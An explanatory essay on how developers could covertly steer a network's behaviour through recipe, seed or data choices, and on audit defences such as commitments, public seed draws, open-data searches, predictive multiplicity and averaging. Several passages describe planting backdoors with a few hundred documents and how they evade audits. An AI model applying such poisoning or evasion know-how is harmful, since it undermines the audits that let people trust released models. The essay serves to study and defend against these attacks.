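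Dividing the choices between two parties would help more. One could publish the training code and the other could commit to the data, each before seeing the other's choice. Neither could then test the exact combination in advance. However, the CIFAR-10 attack kept most of its effect under a training recipe it had not targeted, so whoever picks the data may need only a rough idea of the code.

The developer could also adopt defaults published before the project began and explain every departure. A default from several years ago is hard to suspect if its creators could not have foreseen this dataset or these questions. But the developer still chooses which defaults to adopt, and old ones rarely fit new hardware or larger models. Cryptographers tried a similar idea with "minimal" curves, which avoid arbitrary constants by taking the smallest coefficient that meets certain criteria. Bernstein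 and colleagues counted 294,912 defensible ways to define those criteria, which leaves about 18 bits of freedom.

Speed was the criterion that gave a would-be saboteur the most trouble. If users accept only the fastest curve in public tests on many devices, a manipulated curve has to be the fastest, and one existing curve was already very hard to beat. A developer could likewise promise to use whichever recipe achieves the lowest held-out loss for a fixed amount of compute. This would rule out poor recipes, but many recipes score almost equally well and still produce models that behave differently off-distribution. The developer could publish a list of these near-tied recipes and choose among them by public draw, which would prevent it from picking the one that did what it wanted in private trials. It could still influence the result by choosing which recipes to list.

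### Open data that others can search

Publishing the data lets anyone look for planted or slanted material. Searching for a particular company's name takes little effort, but a search works only if the searcher knows what to look for. Reading documents at random would almost never uncover an attack like the one by Souly and colleagues. If ordinary documents were as long as the 250 planted ones, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents, and somebody who read 10,000 would have a 1.6 per cent chance of finding a planted one. An automated search for gibberish would do much better, but it would find nothing in the lists of numbers that can give a model a love of cats.

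A published training set also doesn't show what the developer left out. To find the 16 deleted reports of harm, outsiders would need the unfiltered data and the filter code. Even the unfiltered data reflects earlier decisions about which sites to collect from and when.

Someone also has to do the checking. When Bernstein and colleagues ran the procedure in the 2005 Brainpool standard, it did not produce the standard's own curves at any size below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document contained a procedure that did produce them. Ten years after the standard appeared, Bernstein and colleagues found no mention of the mismatch in the later documents or on Brainpool's web pages, even though the standard's main attraction was that anyone could verify it. A training dataset is far larger than a page of formulas, so a developer who relies on outside scrutiny should probably pay for some of it.

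Outsiders who search also have many choices, which can produce false alarms. If an auditor runs 1,000 independent tests for odd leanings, each with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one alarm is about 63 per cent even for an honest developer. Bernstein and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because readers might suspect that they had noticed the string BADA55 in a curve and only then called it their target. They answered by publishing two quite different procedures that both led to the string. Auditors can avoid the suspicion by committing to a list of tests before they see the network.

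## Training many networks and comparing or averaging them

The developer or an auditor can train many networks from a committed recipe, each with a different seed. Comparing them shows which answers depend on the seed, and averaging them makes the final answer depend less on any one run.

### Disagreement between equally good models

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity when models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions. They start from the most accurate model of a given type. Any other model of that type counts as a competitor if its error rate is higher by no more than a chosen tolerance. They then calculate two numbers:

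- Ambiguity is the share of people who get a different prediction from at least one competitor.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single competitor replaced the best model.

Suppose 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and each of four classifiers is wrong about a different group. Each classifier has an error rate of 25 per cent. Any two classifiers disagree about the two groups that one or the other gets wrong, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. The ambiguity is 100 per cent, because everybody's prediction depends on which classifier the developer picks.

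Marx and colleagues used American records to measure how much similarly accurate classifiers disagree about whether a person will be arrested again. On the COMPAS dataset, the best linear classifier misclassified 32.7 per cent of people. A competitor one percentage point less accurate changed 17 per cent of the predictions, and 44 per cent of people got a different prediction from at least one competitor. This second share, called the ambiguity, ranged from 4 to 53 per cent across eight datasets. For predictions of arrest for violent crime, the ambiguity was 72.9 per cent among African-Americans and 37.2 per cent among white people.

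These classifiers make many errors, so they can disagree often. Two yes-or-no classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy is at most the tolerance plus twice the best model's error rate. With an error rate of 2 per cent and a tolerance of one point, it can't exceed 5 per cent. But this limit applies only to data like that used to measure the error rate, and doesn't restrict how much two networks can disagree off-distribution.

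Comparing models by their yes-or-no answers can also hide disagreement about probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions but put one person's risk at 9.3 and 40.0 per cent. Such differences in probability can change the decisions of a guardrail with a threshold below 1 per cent.

When runs of the same recipe disagree about a question, the data and the recipe do not determine the answer. The software could then block the action or pass it to a person. Marx and colleagues suggest that developers report multiplicity as routinely as test error, and consider giving people the favourable prediction where models conflict. Agreement between runs is less informative, because every run can make the same mistake, as runs of the BERT recipe did on passive sentences.

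### What a sample of runs misses

Marx and colleagues could account for every competitor because their classifiers were linear. For each person, they had software search for the most accurate classifier that reversed that person's prediction, and checked whether its error rate was within the tolerance. They also tried the simpler method of training 1,100 classifiers with different regularisation settings and comparing them. On the COMPAS records, this found an ambiguity of 10 per cent instead of 44, and a discrepancy of 7 per cent instead of 17. They conclude that such a sample can detect multiplicity but can't rule it out.

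The full search includes classifiers that ordinary training would rarely produce. It measures how much freedom someone has if they can set the weights directly. If the developer has to use committed code and a public seed, how often each answer appears among ordinary runs matters more.

Estimating that frequency takes many runs when the behaviour is rare. A behaviour present in 1 per cent of runs will be absent from all 20 runs in a sample about 82 per cent of the time, and an auditor needs 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the behaviour appears in none of 20 runs, the auditor can conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 14 per cent of runs have it.

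Training more networks may not help at all against a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough to create one with every seed they tried. If the committed data contain such documents, every network in the auditor's sample probably has the backdoor. The networks would agree on all ordinary tests, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor unless a test happened to include the trigger.

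A small sample is more useful for checking a released network on one known question. Suppose the developer secretly trained 1,000 networks and released the one with the lowest harm estimate for a certain product. That estimate would typically lie about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean of the auditor's 20 runs. Only about one in 200 networks released without such selection would be that far from the mean in either direction. The auditor has to choose the question beforehand, because about five in 1,000 independent questions would show a gap this large by chance.

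### Forcing networks to differ

Networks with different seeds may all rely on the same feature of the input. Teney and colleagues tested this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. During training, every picture indicated the correct label, so a network could rely on any of them. In each of four tests, only one picture still matched the label, and the others were random.

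Ordinary training produced networks that were about 99 per cent accurate on the test where the handwritten digit determined the correct answer. On the other three tests they scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. An auditor who compared only these networks would have missed three other rules that also fit the training data.

To find the other rules, Teney and colleagues trained several networks together and added two penalties to the loss. One penalises overlap between the networks' input gradients, which describe how strongly each pixel affects the answer. Used alone, it needed far more than 32 networks to find anything beyond the handwritten digit, because the networks could satisfy it by relying on different small sets of pixels. The other penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. With both penalties, as few as four networks covered all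 four clues. With eight networks and some further training, the best network for each clue was about as accurate as one trained directly on the kind of data used to test that clue.

The method needs unlabelled examples of the inputs the network will receive in use, and somebody still has to decide which clue is right. The penalties also change the training procedure, so a network found this way is evidence of what the data allow, but the committed code might almost never produce it. Auditors could still write better tests by finding questions on which such networks disagree and putting those questions to the released network.

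### How averaging weakens selection

If 25 networks vary independently, the average of their answers has a standard deviation one fifth as large as a single network's. A developer who searches for a preferred result therefore gains much less with averaging than with a single network. The table gives the expected gain, measured in standard deviations of a single run.

| What the developer publishes | Training runs | Gain |
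|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 single networks | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Best of 40 averages of 25 networks | 1,000 | 0.43 |
| Best of 1,000 averages of 25 networks | 25,000 | 0.65 |
| Average of the best 25 out of 1,000 networks | 1,000 | 2.3 |

In the earlier guardrail example, about one run in 400 let a harmful action through. If the developer averages the log-odds from 25 networks, even the lowest of 1,000 such averages typically corresponds to a probability of about 1.5 per cent. That is well above the 0.5 per cent limit, so the guardrail still blocks the action.

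The last row of the table shows how a developer can get around this protection by choosing which networks to average. For example, a developer who starts 30 runs and discards the five with the least welcome results, claiming they failed, shifts the average by about 0.3 standard deviations. An honest average typically varies by only 0.2. The commitment should therefore fix the number of networks, derive all their seeds from a public draw, and apply the rules on restarts to every run.

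Averaging does not weaken a leaning that the recipe produces in every run, and it can help a developer who chose the recipe for that leaning. In the example of a search over 100 recipes with ten seeds each, the developer could expect a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations in the official run. Seed variation could easily cancel this shift in a single run, but it contributes a standard deviation of only 0.2 to an average of 25 runs, so the developer can count on getting most of the shift.

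### Averages and cautious estimates

The commitment must also specify how to combine the networks' estimates. Suppose 24 networks put the probability of harm at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 40 per cent. The mean of the probabilities is 1.7 per cent, so the software blocks the action. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.13 per cent, so the software allows it. A developer who has already seen the estimates could choose whichever rule gives the preferred result.

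An average over several networks can be wrong even when one of them is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all compatible with the data and one of them correct. If the member with the correct theory is in the minority, a vote can understate the danger, but the committee's highest estimate of the danger can't be lower than the correct one.

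In practice, some theories are more plausible than others. The 2024 paper therefore picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. It proves that, given enough independent observations from an unchanging source, this theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof does not give the number of observations needed.

A simple version for networks would use the highest of the 25 estimates. To get a dangerous action past the guardrail, a developer would then need all 25 networks to underestimate the harm. But the guardrail would also block many acceptable actions. With the variation assumed in the guardrail example, if the correct probability were 0.2 per cent, the highest estimate would typically be about 0.53 per cent, just over the limit. A developer who wanted to block a competitor's product would need only one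 network to give a high estimate. The highest estimate would also be wrong if all 25 networks made the same error.

### Questions that more data cannot settle

If the developer could average over infinitely many networks, or compute the Bayesian posterior exactly, chance would play no part, but the answers could still depend on the prior. This dependence is easy to calculate in the two-weight model trained only on examples with equal inputs.

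Under a Gaussian prior centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, the sum w1 + w2 and the difference w1 − w2 are independent. The training data carry information only about the sum, so they narrow it down to 2 and leave the distribution of the difference unchanged. On the input (1, −1), the model's output is that difference, so the posterior mean is 0, with a standard deviation of 1.4, however many training examples there are.

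With a prior centred on (3, −3), the mean answer is 6, and more examples of the same kind don't change it. If the rule is 2·x1, the correct answer is 2. The sum has the same distribution under both priors, so both give the training data the same probability, and no amount of such data can distinguish between them.

Averaging trained models has the same limitation here. Gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights, so the rule for initial weights acts as the prior. As the number of models grows, the average answer approaches 0 if the developer draws the starting weights from the Gaussian centred on (0, 0), and 6 if the developer draws them from the Gaussian centred on (3, −3).

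Averaging networks gives a measure of spread, which a single network does not. A standard deviation of 1.4 indicates that the data do not determine the answer. But the spread also depends on the prior. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 around zero, the average is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the user would have little reason to suspect that the correct answer is 2.

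The Scientist AI's posterior depends on its prior in the same way. In the cow and camel example, the label "cow" had a probability of 0.8 for a cow on sand because the shape rule was two bits shorter than the background rule. A million more photographs of cows on grass would not change that probability. If the description language instead made the background rule two bits shorter, the probability would be 0.2.

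This is consistent with the theorem in Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper that the posterior converges on the true theory. The theorem assumes that the prior gives the true theory a nonzero probability and that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. The two rules do predict the same observations as long as every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that a bad prior or insufficient data can make the posterior mistaken. By "honest" they mean that the predictor reports this posterior without regard to the consequences, so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

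### When a Bayesian average does worse than one network

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found the same effect in real networks. They sampled networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but follows the posterior much more closely than the usual approximations, and averaged the networks' predictions. They compared this average with a single network trained in the ordinary way, with weight decay.

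With ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the Bayesian average's accuracy was over 5 percentage points higher than the single network's on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. But on the most heavily pixelated photographs, the average was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the single network.

They explain the effect with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background. The corner pixels are black in every training image and have the value 0, so the weights attached to them don't affect any training output, and their posterior is the same as their prior. Each sampled network therefore has random weights there, which add random amounts to the calculation if noise brightens the corners of a test image. In the single network, weight decay has pushed these weights close to zero, so the noise has little effect.

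Izmailov and colleagues prove that this happens along every direction in which the training inputs do not vary. In the two-weight model, x1 − x2 is such a direction. With a prior centred on zero, a linear model's random contributions cancel in the average and only the spread remains. In a deep network they generally do not cancel, because the later layers are not linear. On digits with added noise, the Bayesian average of a fully connected network was 43.2 per cent accurate, compared with 70.6 per cent for the single network. On clean digits, both scored above 98 per cent.

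Their proposed repair is a different prior for the first layer, called EmpCov. It lets the weights vary widely only along directions in which the training inputs vary:

covariance of the weights = α × covariance of the inputs + ε × identity matrix

Here ε is a small constant. With this prior, a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits rose from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent. The prior helped little with brightened or foggy images, for which Izmailov and colleagues designed another prior. In another test, where ten pixels revealed the label during training but not afterwards, EmpCov lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent.

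EmpCov in effect assumes that a direction in which the training inputs never vary does not matter. This is a good assumption for noise in the corner of a picture, but it would make the two-weight model more confident in a wrong answer. On (1, −1), the model would give an answer close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.14 if ε is 0.01.

A developer can easily commit to this prior, because a formula determines it from the training inputs without using the labels. But the developer still chooses α and ε. Izmailov and colleagues also tried a wider family of such priors, and different priors worked best against different kinds of damage. A developer who knows which off-distribution questions matter could therefore choose among these priors accordingly.

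Averages of ordinarily trained networks did better than the Bayesian average on most kinds of damaged images. Izmailov and colleagues averaged ten networks, each trained with weight decay, so all ten had weights near zero for the corner pixels. This is a practical argument for ordinary averaging, but the success of averaging also depends on assuming that small weights are safe. Single networks trained without weight decay did worse on most kinds of damaged digits when they started from larger weights.

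### What large models can afford

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is far too slow for large models. Even with the small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each sampling run took 1.5 to 3 hours on eight data-centre GPUs or comparable hardware.

Ordinary averaging of 25 networks takes 25 times as much compute as a single network, both for training and for every answer. If the training budget is fixed, each network could have a fifth of the weights and see a fifth of the text. Each would then be weaker, which few developers of leading models would accept.

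A developer can reduce the compute needed to answer each question by training one more network to imitate the average. But this network comes from a single run with its own seed, so like any other network, it can differ from the average on questions whose answers its training examples do not determine.

The 2026 design for the Scientist AI includes a form of averaging that takes less compute than training many networks. A component called the Explainer generates statements that might be relevant to a question, such as a sketch of a proof, and the system averages the predictor's answer over a small sample of them. Averaging can reduce errors that differ from one line of reasoning to the next, but it does not remove a bias that affects them all, because the same network evaluates every statement.

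Developers can save compute by fine-tuning one base model many times, but the resulting networks all share any biases the base model has. If pre-training and fine-tuning each account for half the variance between complete training runs, averaging 25 fine-tuned versions of one base model lowers the standard deviation only to 0.72 times that of a single network, compared with 0.2 times for 25 complete runs.

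Retraining only the last layer takes even less computation, but it can be misleading. Teney and colleagues tried it on a network that detects tumours in tissue images. Ten complete training runs by other researchers had varied widely in accuracy on images from new hospitals. When Teney and colleagues kept one finished network and retrained only its last layer, accuracy on new hospitals averaged 68.4 per cent and hardly varied between seeds. When they added the penalties that force networks to differ, the same fixed layers supported very different classifiers. The best classifier from each attempt averaged 81.6 per cent, and some classifiers did worse than the ordinary ones. An auditor who relied on the ordinary reruns would have wrongly concluded that the data largely determined the classifier.

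Small-scale copies repeat every stage of training, but they sample a different distribution from the large model's. For language models, auditors can start with the PolyPythias networks, whose differing answers are a case of predictive multiplicity. The ten seeds at each size are enough to reveal common disagreements, but a behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of runs has about a 90 per cent chance of appearing in none of the ten.
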